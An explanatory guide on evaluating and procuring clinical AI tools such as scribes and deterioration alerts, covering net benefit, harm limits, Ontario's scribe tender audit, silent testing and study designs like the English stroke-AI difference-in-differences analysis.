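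Before go-live, the hours freed are only an estimate. *Digital and Data Benefits Framework 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to valuing technology projects, suggests modelling worst and best cases, for example 70% adoption with a 15% cut in task time and 90% adoption with a 30% cut. For a GP who spends six minutes on each of 20 notes a day, the worst case gives a saving of 6 × 0.15 × 20 × 0.7 = 12.6 minutes a day, and the best case gives 6 × 0.30 × 20 × 0.9 = 32.4 minutes. Even the best case falls short of the supplier's 40 minutes, which would require every GP to save a third of the note time in every consultation.

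The practices should base their target on the scribe's price instead of the supplier's claim. Suppose the scribe costs £1,500 per GP per year, including training and checks, and the practices want it to reduce evening work. If it saves each GP 40 minutes a week over 45 working weeks, that is 30 hours a year, at £50 for each hour saved. At 20 minutes a week, the price doubles to £100 an hour. If the partners would pay £50 an hour but not £100, then 40 minutes a week is the smallest effect worth paying for. This is a judgement, but they have made it before seeing any results. The target is only a quarter of what the supplier's claim implies for a GP who works four days a week.

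As a rule of thumb, an evaluation needs four times as many doctors or patients to detect an effect half as large.

Some buyers write benefits into the contract. According to the King's Fund, East Lancashire Hospitals, an NHS trust, piloted an AI scribe, evaluated the benefits and then signed a contract that sets out how to measure and share them. Suppliers at the charity's roundtable said they were willing to accept the risk in this kind of contract. A buyer can test this by putting such a clause in the tender.

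### When is an alert worth answering?

Minutes are the wrong unit for a tool that flags patients. A ward alert that finds people whose condition is about to worsen also sends nurses to people who are fine, and the buyer has to weigh one against the other. Vickers and colleagues proposed a way of doing so in 2006, according to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, a guide for clinicians. They called the result net benefit:

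net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of correct alerts, FP (false positives) is the number of false alerts, and p is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. A ward sister who would have nurses review ten patients to find one who is deteriorating has a p of 10%. She accepts nine unnecessary reviews for one useful one, so each false alert subtracts a ninth of what a correct alert adds, which is p/(1 − p). Comparing harms directly also gives p. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that is four times as bad as a needless invasive procedure, which makes p 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

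Take 1,000 admissions, of whom 50 deteriorate. The tool raises 150 alerts and 30 of them are right. With p at 10%:

30/1,000 − (120/1,000) × (0.10/0.90) = 0.030 − 0.013 = +0.017

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of p and adds two policies that need no software. Alerting on everyone gives all 1,000 patients the additional review, which catches all 50 deteriorations but makes 950 of the reviews unnecessary. Alerting on no one scores zero by definition.

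| p | Patients staff would review to find one | The tool | Alert on everyone | Alert on no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | +0.028 | +0.031 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | +0.017 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 0 | −0.188 | 0 |
| 25% | 4 | −0.010 | −0.267 | 0 |

A score of +0.017 is as good as 17 correct alerts and no false ones per 1,000 admissions. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) likewise equates a gain of 0.01 with one more correctly identified patient per 100. The best possible score here is 0.05, which a perfect tool would reach by flagging all 50 patients and no one else.

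The tool's score reaches zero when p is 20% because that is its positive predictive value (30 of 150). *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) proves that the score always reaches zero where p equals the positive predictive value. A tool beats alerting on no one only when the share of flagged patients who have the condition is above p, and it beats alerting on everyone only when the share of unflagged patients who have it is below p. Here, 20 of the 850 unflagged patients deteriorate, or 2.4%, so the tool is worth having for any ward whose p lies between 2.4% and 20%. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of the updated Epic Sepsis Model, 13% of the patients it flagged at the University of Michigan's hospital had sepsis. By this measure, the model would help staff who are prepared to review ten patients to find one case, but staff who would review only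 five would be better off without it.

A ward that already has a warning system should compare the tool with that system. Suppose nurses use a paper score that raises 200 alerts per 1,000 admissions, 32 of them correct. The score finds two more deteriorating patients than the software, but it also raises 48 more false alerts. At a p of 10%, its net benefit is 0.032 − 0.168/9 = 0.013, about 0.003 lower than the software's. That difference is equivalent to finding three more patients per 1,000 admissions with no extra false alerts. The health service can reasonably ask the supplier whether that small margin justifies a licence fee.

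The main danger is choosing p late, because a supplier who can pick it after the results come in can make the tool above look either useful or harmful. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary unless p reflects the real harms and benefits of the action. Ward staff should choose p before anyone sees the data, perhaps as a range such as 5% to 15%. Chance also matters, because with only 150 alerts, the true positive predictive value in the example could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 27%.

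Net benefit also counts every correct alert in full, even if a nurse was already treating the patient. It is a better summary of accuracy than the AUROC, but an evaluation still has to measure deaths, transfers to intensive care and time to treatment separately.

### From the hazard log to a harm limit

English buyers must keep hazard logs, most of which use a grid to combine severity (minor to catastrophic) and likelihood (very low to very high) into a score from 1 to 5. A practice using an AI scribe might score an omitted allergy as 3, then lower it to 2 because doctors read the drafts. NHS England has said it will publish template hazard logs for scribes, so practices may not have to write their own from scratch.

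That score will probably stay at 2 unless someone counts the omitted allergies, so the entry needs a harm limit beside it. The table gives typical harms and illustrative limits a buyer might set. Each service would need its own baseline.

| Tool | Typical harm | What to count | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-prediction tool | Missed cases, while staff trust the silence | Deteriorating patients with no alert | Review if the tool catches fewer than 45% in a quarter with 50 cases, against 60% expected |
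| Risk-prediction tool | Alert fatigue | Share of alerts that a nurse opens within 30 minutes | Raise the alert threshold or pause if it stays under half for four weeks |
| Triage tool | Longer waits for people it moves down the queue | Waiting time of the slowest 5% of unflagged patients | Switch off reordering if the wait grows by a day |
| Scribe | False or missing entries in the record | Clinically significant errors in signed notes | Check more notes, then pause, if errors reach a set number |
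| Any | More errors for some groups of patients | The same measures, by group | Review if one group fares clearly worse |

Filling in one of these rows can take a lot of work, as AI scribes show. Staff told the King's Fund about scribes that invented medications and diagnoses or put a limb or organ on the wrong side of the body. The charity cites estimates that about 1% of scribe notes contain a clinically significant error, and research that finds errors in about 20% of manual records. This comparison favours the software, because the 1% counts only clinically significant errors while the 20% appears to count all errors. Here too, a buyer needs a baseline, from an audit of manual notes that uses the same definition of error.

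If 1% of signed notes contain a significant error, a group of 20 GPs who each write 20 notes a day would sign four such notes a day. Suppose the practices check 200 signed notes a month and act if they find five or more with errors. If the true rate is 1%, they will reach five by chance in about one month in twenty, which gives a 47% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. If the rate rises to 3%, they will reach five in about seven months out of ten. Because false alarms are likely, it would be sensible to check 200 more notes after a first alarm and pause the scribe only if the second batch also reaches five. At three minutes a note, the monthly audit takes ten hours of a clinician's time, which should be included in the cost of the tool.

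The checker should read the signed notes, not the raw drafts, because the hazard log relies on doctors to catch errors before they sign. The King's Fund sees a clear risk that doctors will start approving drafts without really reading them. Some suppliers can already report how often each doctor corrects a draft. If that rate falls towards zero, it may mean that the software has improved or that doctors are not checking the drafts, and only the audit can show which.

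Errors may affect some patients more than others. In *Reflections on emerging evidence for Ambient Voice Technology*, Mackillop (2026) lists unequal performance across accents, dialects and languages among the concerns in a *BMJ* analysis by Eccles and colleagues. Mackillop is a chief medical officer at Optum, which sells an AI scribe to the NHS, so acknowledging this concern runs against the company's interest. However, the King's Fund reports tests in a simulated GP practice in which accents made little difference to most interactions, while microphone placement and background noise clearly affected accuracy. Both could be right, because a tool can perform well on average and still work badly for a few patients.

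It is hard for a single hospital to tell whether an alert works equally well for every ethnic group, because the numbers are small. If one in ten of the 50 deteriorating patients belongs to a particular group, that group has only five patients. An alert that catches three of them has an observed sensitivity of 60%, the same as for everyone else, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The hospital can use its own count to spot a gross failure. To detect smaller differences, it should require the supplier to provide results by group, pooled across many hospitals, before it signs the contract.

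### A specification for an invented purchase

The six practices and the prices below are hypothetical. Three practices buy the scribe and three wait. The plan counts every GP in the first three, including those who never switch the scribe on, because counting only keen users would make it look better than it is. It compares the same calendar months in two successive years, since evening work rises in winter. Six practices may be too few to detect the target effect, so a statistician has to check that before anyone signs. The rule at the end uses a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

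| Item | What the practices write down |
|---|---|
| Purchase | A scribe for 20 GPs in three practices, from 1 June 2027 to 31 July 2028, with options to extend by six months or two years |
| Supplier's claim | Two minutes saved per consultation |
| Logic model | GPs use the scribe, finish notes during the clinic and do less record work in the evening. The practices expect no additional appointments and no cash saving |
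| Yearly cost | £30,000: licences £14,400, training and connection to the record system £6,000, 120 hours of note checks £9,600 |
| Primary outcome | Minutes in the record system before 8:00, after 18:30 or at weekends, as a mean per GP per working week, from the system's own log |
| Baseline | February to April 2027, in all six practices |
| Comparator | Three neighbouring practices, also with 20 GPs, that wait until after the decision |
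| Time point | February to April 2028. The effect is the change since baseline in the scribe practices minus the change in the waiting practices |
| Smallest effect worth paying for | A fall of 40 minutes per GP per week |
| Supporting measures | Share of consultations with the scribe on (at least 60% expected), minutes per note, appointments per GP, and which patients decline the scribe and why |
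| Harm limit: errors | Five or more clinically significant errors in 200 signed notes in a month: check 200 more within two weeks, and pause if they also contain five |
| Harm limit: one serious case | An error in a note contributes to harm to a patient: pause the same day |
| Harm limit: unequal errors | Four or more significant errors in three months among 150 notes for patients whose first language is not English: review |
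| Harm limit: workload | Evening work above baseline by 20 minutes a week in any month after the third: review |
| Analysis | Local NHS analysts, following a dated plan that the supplier has seen but cannot change |
| Decision | The partners of all six practices, on 12 June 2028 |
| Continue | The fall is at least 40 minutes, the whole confidence interval is above zero, and no pause is in force. Take the two-year option and offer the scribe to the waiting practices |
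| Stop | The whole interval is below 40 minutes, or the supplier has not fixed the cause of a pause. Let the contract end on 31 July |
| Extend | Any other result. Buy six more months for the same three practices, measure once more, and stop unless the result then meets the conditions for continuing |

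## What can testing before go-live show?

The six practices in that invented purchase will not know until June 2028 whether their scribe has reduced evening work. They could find out much sooner, and for much less money, whether a product makes too many mistakes to be worth trying. A buyer can test every bidder's product on the same cases before choosing one. It can then run the winner on the buyer's own stored records, which is the cheapest form of local validation, and finally run it silently on live patients. Staff do not act on the output in any of these tests, so the tests cannot show whether care improves.

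### How Ontario chose its scribes

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes through a competition. Since April 2025, doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists have been able to buy from these vendors, though they may also buy from others. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examines how the agency chose the vendors.

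In the first stage, vendors declared that they met the mandatory requirements, which included security controls and comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored each bid out of 530.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| (of which bias controls) | (10) | (2%) | (6) |
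| System security, including risk assessments and outside audits | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, such as training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion. A bidder could therefore score zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security, take full marks for the rest, and finish with:

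530 − 20 − 10 − 93 = 407

That is 36 points above the pass mark of 371 and slightly more than the average approved vendor scored. A company with no presence in Ontario lost 159 of the 530 points, so it needed full marks on everything else to pass. The average vendor earned 12 of the 20 points for accuracy, so the extreme case is probably hypothetical, but the rules allowed it.

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors sent back the notes their scribes produced, and medical professionals from two provincial bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, checked them for errors. The professionals found errors in the notes of all 20 approved vendors. Nine scribes made up content, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen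 left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both.

Real performance may have been worse, because the vendors produced the notes offline. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but they could have run each recording several times and picked the best result. If a scribe makes a serious error on a recording half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one note without a serious error. The Auditor General describes this as a risk and does not report that any vendor did it. The test also used only two recordings, so an error that a scribe makes in one consultation in ten had an 81% chance of appearing in neither.

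Supply Ontario also relied on the vendors' word about security. Eleven of the 20 supplied no outside security report, and five supplied no risk or privacy assessments. Supply Ontario's public page about the list, *Tender-20123*, says vendors had to provide at least one recognised certification, but the bidding rules let them give a date for providing it instead. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes, call this reliance on unchecked claims the most significant finding, ahead of the invented content. Their ranking is reasonable, because the competition did detect the invented content.

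### Ontario's replies

The only request Supply Ontario rejected outright was to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. It considers the weight appropriate once the mandatory requirements are counted. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, though in its reply it mentioned security and privacy but not accuracy. It will require vendors to submit the results of bias tests, whereas the scribe bidders only had to describe their processes. It agreed with the recommendation to make live demonstrations mandatory, but promised only to consider using them.

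The minimum scores matter more than the weights because a minimum score for accuracy excludes bidders whose notes are too inaccurate, however few points accuracy is worth. Without one, a bidder could make up for inaccurate notes with points for having a head office in Toronto, even if accuracy were worth 100 points.

The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors arose in testing, not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He was right, and the audit does not show how many errors reached patients' records. But doctors could then buy the products that had made errors in testing.

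Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objects in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that the test covered scribes from 2024 and that newer ones are better. The test shows little about what a doctor would buy today, but newer scribes still make errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and found at least one verified error in 31% of the 565 notes. The share was 25% after they set aside invented names and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. The lead author works for Composo, which sells tools for checking AI output, and so has an interest in the subject. But the team has published its method, and two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 errors they checked between them. The study did not include any 2024 products,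 so it cannot show how much scribes have improved.

If scribes improve as fast as Falk says, a single test at the start is a poor basis for a vendor list that runs until April 2028, with an optional fourth year. By July 2026 the list had grown to 29 vendors.

Live testing is practical on a large scale. Canada Health Infoway, a publicly funded body, offered up to 10,000 clinicians free AI scribe licences for a year. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a record of a meeting of health leaders, reports that Infoway's advisers first took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. Canada Health Infoway's *AI Scribe Program* names nine selected vendors, eight of which are also on Ontario's list.

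### A test for bidders

A more demanding version of Ontario's test might go like this:

1. Record 60 consultations with actors, and write down the facts that each note must contain.
2. Keep the recordings secret until the day. Play each one once to every bidder's standard product, in a room the buyer controls, and take the notes straight from the software. Write down the version.
3. Ask several clinicians to write notes from the same recordings.
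4. Give every note to two reviewers who do not know who or what wrote it, and who count clinically significant errors by a written definition.
5. Reject any product whose error rate is above a limit set in advance. Compare the rest on price and features.

The buyer should hold the recordings, fact lists and notes, because it will need the same set again later and a supplier that keeps the recordings can tune its product to them. The buyer can still tell bidders how they did.

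The choice of consultations affects how much a test reveals. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products used in Canadian primary care, found that side conversations, several speakers and complex conditions all affected quality. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone, and that some notes recorded planned tests as done. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the notes of two products recorded the splint as fitted. A scripted test can include all of these situations.

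A test of AI scribes needs notes written by humans for comparison, because doctors make mistakes too. The US Veterans Health Administration, a public health system, tested 11 AI scribes against 18 clinicians on five recorded visits (UW Medicine, 2026). According to NEJM Clinician, the speakers wore masks in one recording, another had background noise, and two featured accents. The human notes scored higher on all five visits. On the visit with background noise, they scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

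Quality scores like these can hide errors. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient evaluation, the AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough but scored slightly lower for accuracy. The evaluators compared only 18 pairs of notes, all they could collect before the trial was due to start. Even if none of 18 notes contains a serious error, the true rate could be as high as 15%.

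A buyer has to settle what counts as an error before the test. When Fox and colleagues used AI models to review the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the review standard. A buyer therefore cannot compare suppliers' published error rates, only the rates from its own test.

Sixty recordings are enough to exclude a bad product, but not to rank good ones. If a scribe never records a wrong drug in 60 consultations that each mention a drug, its true error rate is probably below 5%. A buyer would need about 290 notes from each product to tell one with errors in 20% of notes from one with errors in 30%, or somewhat fewer if both are tested on the same recordings. The automated review in *One note in three* cost about $530 for 565 notes, so the main expense is making and playing the recordings.

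The test cannot show how the scribe will work with the microphones in the buyer's own rooms, or whether a tired GP will notice a wrong drug in the note before signing it.

### Running the tool on stored records

A hospital can run the product on past patients' data and check its output against what happened to those patients. This test mainly suits tools that read scans or health records, because a service rarely has recordings of past consultations.

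The supplier first locks the version and settings. An analyst picks a recent period and includes every eligible patient, because leaving out those with messy records makes a tool look better. A clinician defines the outcome, such as death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of the score. The tool then scores each patient using only what staff knew at the time.

Tests on past records often give the tool information that was not yet available at the time. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 9:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 11:00. If the database files the result under 9:00, a test of the tool's 9:00 prediction will include a result that nobody had until 11:00. The analyst needs to know when each item reached the record, and should leave out any item whose arrival time is unknown.

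The test uses measures that the buyer should already have chosen, such as sensitivity, positive predictive value and net benefit at the proposed threshold, and the number of alerts per day. The hospital should also check calibration, which is whether predicted risks match actual outcomes. For example, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk should deteriorate. A tool trained on sicker patients may rank the hospital's own patients correctly but overestimate the risk for nearly all of them, which would trigger far too many alerts.

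The hospital should hold the outcome data and do the analysis. The software can produce the scores on the hospital's own computers, and the supplier should see the outcomes only once the scores are final.

Records also contain mistakes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AI models and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. Nearly half of the disagreements were due to human error. A clinician should therefore review a sample of the cases in which the tool and the record disagree.

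Stored records also reflect the care patients received. If a nurse noticed that a patient was getting worse and prevented a collapse, the record shows no collapse, so a correct alert counts as a false one. Old records also can't show whether that nurse would have read the alert.

### Silent running

In silent running, which some researchers call shadow mode, the tool processes live patient data while the hospital stores its output where staff cannot see it. The hospital can then check whether the software works with its data as they arrive, with delays and gaps.

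*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test at Great Ormond Street Hospital, an NHS children's hospital in London. Researchers there ran their own length-of-stay model on all 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services from January to June 2024. The model made each prediction on admission, and the team compared it with the actual stay. They reported the results by month, which would have shown any gradual loss of accuracy.

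*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS trust ran the kind of software tested in the LungIMPACT trial silently, with its output hidden from radiologists. Because the output was hidden, the trust could approve the work as a service evaluation. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and to prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires. The likelihood ratings in a hazard log can then be based on a count of actual errors. Approval is more demanding in the US. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a silent study there typically needs review by an ethics board, which must also decide whether the software is a medical device.

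Besides accuracy, the hospital should record how long each result takes, how often data are missing, and how many patients fall outside the group the tool was built for. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes recording all three when testing a locked model.

A hospital can also note what staff were already doing when each alert would have fired. If a ward's tool gives 120 correct alerts, but in 70 of those cases a nurse had already called a doctor, the tool can help at most 50 patients.

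AI scribes can also run silently. The software drafts a note that the doctor doesn't see while the doctor writes the usual one, and reviewers compare both with a recording of the consultation. The patients recorded get no benefit from the test, so they have to know about the recording and be able to refuse it.

The hospital should store the output and the outcomes itself. The supplier may need access to fix a broken data feed, but if the supplier adjusts the model during the run, the hospital has to start counting again. The plan has to cover what happens if the tool detects something that staff missed. With chest X-rays, a radiologist could review the strongest disagreements between the tool and staff each week and recall a patient if necessary.

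There is no agreed standard for testing before go-live. The scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (July 2026) found that methods vary, and it cites another review that found no formal guidance. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap. A report that a tool ran in shadow mode may therefore mean that its results were analysed over six months of admissions, or only that someone checked for two weeks that the software did not crash.

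Poursoltan and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, a state university with its own hospitals, say that silent running cannot show whether a tool improves outcomes. Nurses do not see the alerts, so they cannot ignore them, trust them too much or act on them in time. Once staff respond to alerts, accuracy becomes harder to measure. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a collapse, the alert will look false, and a tool that works well will seem to be getting worse. The silent period may therefore be the last chance to measure accuracy without this distortion, and the hospital should keep the results for later monitoring.

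### Setting the alert threshold

Most risk-prediction tools produce a score, and someone must decide which score triggers an alert. Suppose the ward tool from the net benefit example runs silently for 120 days on 4,000 admissions, of whom 200 deteriorate. The hospital can then work out what would have happened at each threshold. The last column uses a p of 10%, meaning staff are willing to review ten patients to find one who will deteriorate.

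| Alert at a score of | Alerts | Correct alerts | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alerts per day | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,120 | 160 | 80% | 14% | 9.3 | +0.013 |
| 45 | 600 | 120 | 60% | 20% | 5.0 | +0.017 |
| 60 | 280 | 84 | 42% | 30% | 2.3 | +0.016 |

A threshold of 45 has the highest net benefit, but the difference from 60 is tiny, so the choice may depend on staffing. If each review takes 20 minutes, five alerts a day take 100 minutes and nine take three hours. A team that can manage only three reviews a day should start at 60 and accept that it will miss 36 deteriorating patients whom the lower threshold would have found, or the hospital can add staff and include them in the cost of the tool. Some days will also be busier than average. At a threshold of 45, if alerts arrive at random, there will be ten or more in a day about once a month.

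A threshold that looks best on one set of patients will usually do a little worse on the next, so the hospital can choose the threshold from the first two months of data and check it on the last two. The hospital should then write the threshold into the evaluation plan.

### Enough cases in every group

The five cases in the earlier ward example were too few to show whether an alert works as well for one group as for others. The precision of a group's sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cases in the group, not the number of patients, because only patients with the condition count towards sensitivity. The table assumes a true sensitivity of 60%, a hospital that admits 1,000 patients a month, 5% of whom deteriorate, and a group that makes up a tenth of its patients.

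| Cases in the group | Approximate margin of error | Admissions needed across the hospital | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points | 4,000 | 4 months |
| 41 | ±15 points | 8,200 | 8 months |
| 92 | ±10 points | 18,400 | 18 months |
| 369 | ±5 points | 73,800 | 6 years |

A four-month silent run is too short to estimate sensitivity precisely for this group. Three years of stored records would contain about 180 cases, enough to estimate it to within about seven percentage points. The hospital should therefore check sensitivity by group on stored records, or pool its results with other hospitals that use the same version. It should also name the groups in advance, as it does the outcomes.

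False alerts are easier to check because most patients do not deteriorate. About 380 patients in the group stay well during the silent run, enough to estimate the share who trigger a false alert to within about three percentage points.

Testing on more cases does not correct a biased recorded outcome. If doctors underdiagnose a condition in one group, the record will list too few cases, and the tool will seem to miss fewer than it does. Death and transfer to intensive care depend less on doctors' judgement than a diagnosis code does, although doctors still decide whom to transfer.

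A buyer of AI scribes can create its own test cases. Actors with different accents can read the same 30 scripts, so that any difference in errors comes from the speaker and not from the medical content. Ontario's list describes the products as able to handle diverse accents, but bidders did not have to submit any test results.

### When the supplier changes the model

Participants at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting heard that accuracy, bias and data security can all change as products develop. A service therefore has to test again when a product changes, which it can do only if it knows about the change. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of their three AI scribes and had to identify the products by date.

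The contract should require notice of each change, a version number, and access to the old version until the buyer has tested the new one. What to retest depends on the change.

| What changes | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The AI model behind a scribe | All the secret recordings, including the accents, with the old and new versions side by side |
| A scribe's note template | Omissions, above all diagnoses, allergies and follow-up plans |
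| A new version of a risk score | Stored records, including each patient group, then a short silent run beside the old version. Choose the threshold again |
| A new function, such as suggesting a diagnosis | A new test for that function, the safety file, and whether the product now counts as a medical device |
| The hospital's own systems, such as a new laboratory database | Missing data, delays and alerts per day in a short silent run |

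The template is on the list because one scribe in *One note in three* repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient, in both templates tested. The risk score needs a new threshold because a score of 45 may not mean the same risk in the new version. If the hospital keeps the old threshold, the number of alerts could suddenly double.

Results from small retests need careful interpretation. Suppose the old version of a scribe makes significant errors in 6 of the 60 recordings and the new one in 9, because it corrects two of the faulty notes but introduces errors in five others. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as five to two would happen almost half the time, so the test does not show that the new version is worse. A clinician should still read the five notes with new errors. If one of them records an allergy that the patient does not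 have, the practice has a good reason to delay the update, even though the difference in error counts is not statistically significant.

Some suppliers run a single version for all their customers and will refuse to keep an old one running. The buyer should then at least insist on being told the exact date of each change.

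## Which study designs can tell whether a tool changed anything?

Once staff act on a tool's output, a health service can ask whether the tool helps patients, and the answer depends on whom it compares them with. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of stroke patients who had a clot removed by thrombectomy doubled at 26 English hospitals that introduced AI software for reading brain scans, and rose by more than 60% at the 81 other hospitals that admit stroke patients. A hospital that looked only at its own figures would credit the software with the whole increase, although something else was raising the rate everywhere.

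Study designs differ in which other explanations for a change they can rule out. Stronger designs usually need more sites and more time, so a buyer has to decide how much certainty a purchase warrants.

### Comparing a service with its own past

A before-and-after study compares the same service before and after the tool arrives. Because each hospital is compared with itself, lasting differences between hospitals, such as an older population, cancel out. The design cannot separate the tool's effect from that of anything else that changed in the meantime. NHS England mentions a trust that planned to upgrade its electronic record system in the middle of an evaluation, which could have shifted the results regardless of the AI's effect. The timing of the purchase can also distort the comparison, because a trust tends to buy a tool when its waits are at their worst, and very bad figures often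 improve a little without any help.

An interrupted time series tracks monthly figures before and after go-live, so it can account for a trend that was already under way. Suppose the wait for a scan falls steadily from 30 days to 24 in the year before go-live, and from 24 to 18 in the year after. The averages are 27 days and 21, so a before-and-after study would show a six-day improvement. Plotted monthly, the figures form a straight line through the go-live date, with no sign that the tool changed the wait. A year of figures on each side also covers every season equally. But if the hospital hired two radiographers in the month the software arrived, this design can't separate their effect on the wait from the software's.

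### Subtracting the national trend

Difference-in-differences uses hospitals without the tool to estimate what would have happened anyway. The English stroke evaluation can illustrate the method. Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues published its final result in December 2025, in *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*. They had named the share of stroke patients who receive a thrombectomy as the primary outcome.

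| | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% | +2.3 points |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | +1.0 point |
| Difference | | | +1.3 points |

If the evaluation hospitals had gained one point like the others, they would have reached 3.3%. The remaining 1.3 points of their gain are about 210 additional thrombectomies among some 16,200 patients. However, the one-point gain at the other hospitals was also a 63% rise, which would have taken the evaluation hospitals to 3.7%. By that calculation, the software accounts for 0.9 points, or about 140 thrombectomies. Nagaratnam and colleagues compared relative changes and found that the odds of a thrombectomy rose 1.24 times as much at the evaluation hospitals as elsewhere (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43). The estimates of 210 and 140 are both defensible,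 but they differ by a third, so a plan has to name one method in advance.

The interim report did not establish whether the software or a national trend caused the rise. Based on the final figures, both seem to have contributed. Between 40% and 60% of the rise matched the change at other hospitals, and the software is a plausible cause of the rest.

The design assumes that thrombectomy rates in the two groups would have changed in parallel without the software. But the evaluation hospitals were not chosen at random, and they performed more thrombectomies than the comparison hospitals at the start. If a thrombectomy centre in one of their networks extended its opening hours in 2021, their rate would have risen without any software. By the end of the second period, 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals had also adopted stroke AI on their own, up from five before, so if the software works, the comparison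 understates its effect.

The software also lets hospitals share images quickly, and the published analysis measures the effect of the software as a whole. A trust that already shares images well may therefore gain less.

### Patients with the software and patients without

Nagaratnam and colleagues also compared patients within the evaluation hospitals after the software arrived. Staff used it for 54% of these patients, of whom 5.9% had a thrombectomy, against 3.4% of the rest. Some of that gap arose because the patients staff chose to review with AI had more severe strokes and had been in better health beforehand, both of which make a thrombectomy more likely. After adjustment for these differences, the odds ratio was 1.57, and a second method of adjustment reduced it to 1.29.

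The results for thrombolysis, treatment with clot-dissolving drugs, give reason to distrust this kind of comparison. Patients reviewed with AI had twice the odds of receiving the drugs, even after adjustment. Yet after the software arrived, the share of all patients receiving them fell from 15.0% to 13.2% at the evaluation hospitals and from 10.0% to 9.2% at the others. If the software had doubled the odds for half the patients, the rate at the evaluation hospitals should have risen relative to the rate at the others. Staff were probably sending the software the patients they already expected to treat.

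NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that smaller hospitals transferred patients for a thrombectomy 64 minutes sooner when they used the software. The same caution applies to this figure, because it too comes from comparing patients whom staff selected.

Long-term disability would have been a better measure of benefit. The national stroke registry collects it at six months but had results for only 23% of patients, so the researchers used disability at discharge. By that measure, 47.1% of patients reviewed with AI and 45.6% of the others had a good outcome. In each group, 10.5% of patients died in hospital. A buyer who wants six-month disability as the primary outcome will have to pay someone to telephone the patients.

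### Drawing lots

None of these comparisons can rule out that the hospitals with the tool differed in some way that nobody measured. If a lottery decides who gets the tool, any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

In a stepped rollout, every site eventually gets the tool, but the order is random. Twelve hospitals might start in groups of three, one group each quarter, so that each hospital is compared with its own past and with those still waiting. This suits a service that has already decided to buy for everyone but cannot install the software everywhere at once. The main drawback is that more sites have the tool in later months, so the analysis has to separate its effect from other changes over time. An update halfway through would also mean that early and late sites start with different versions.

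The six practices in the invented scribe purchase could draw lots, at no cost, to decide which three get the scribe first. With so few practices, the comparison would give only limited evidence. There are 20 ways to pick three practices out of six, so even if the scribe did nothing, there is a one in 20 chance that the three practices using it would have the three best results.

A cluster trial allocates whole sites or teams at random, which suits tools that change how everyone on a ward works. The cluster can also be a day, as in LungIMPACT, the chest X-ray trial. The same staff and scanners then serve both groups, so differences between hospitals have little effect on the comparison.

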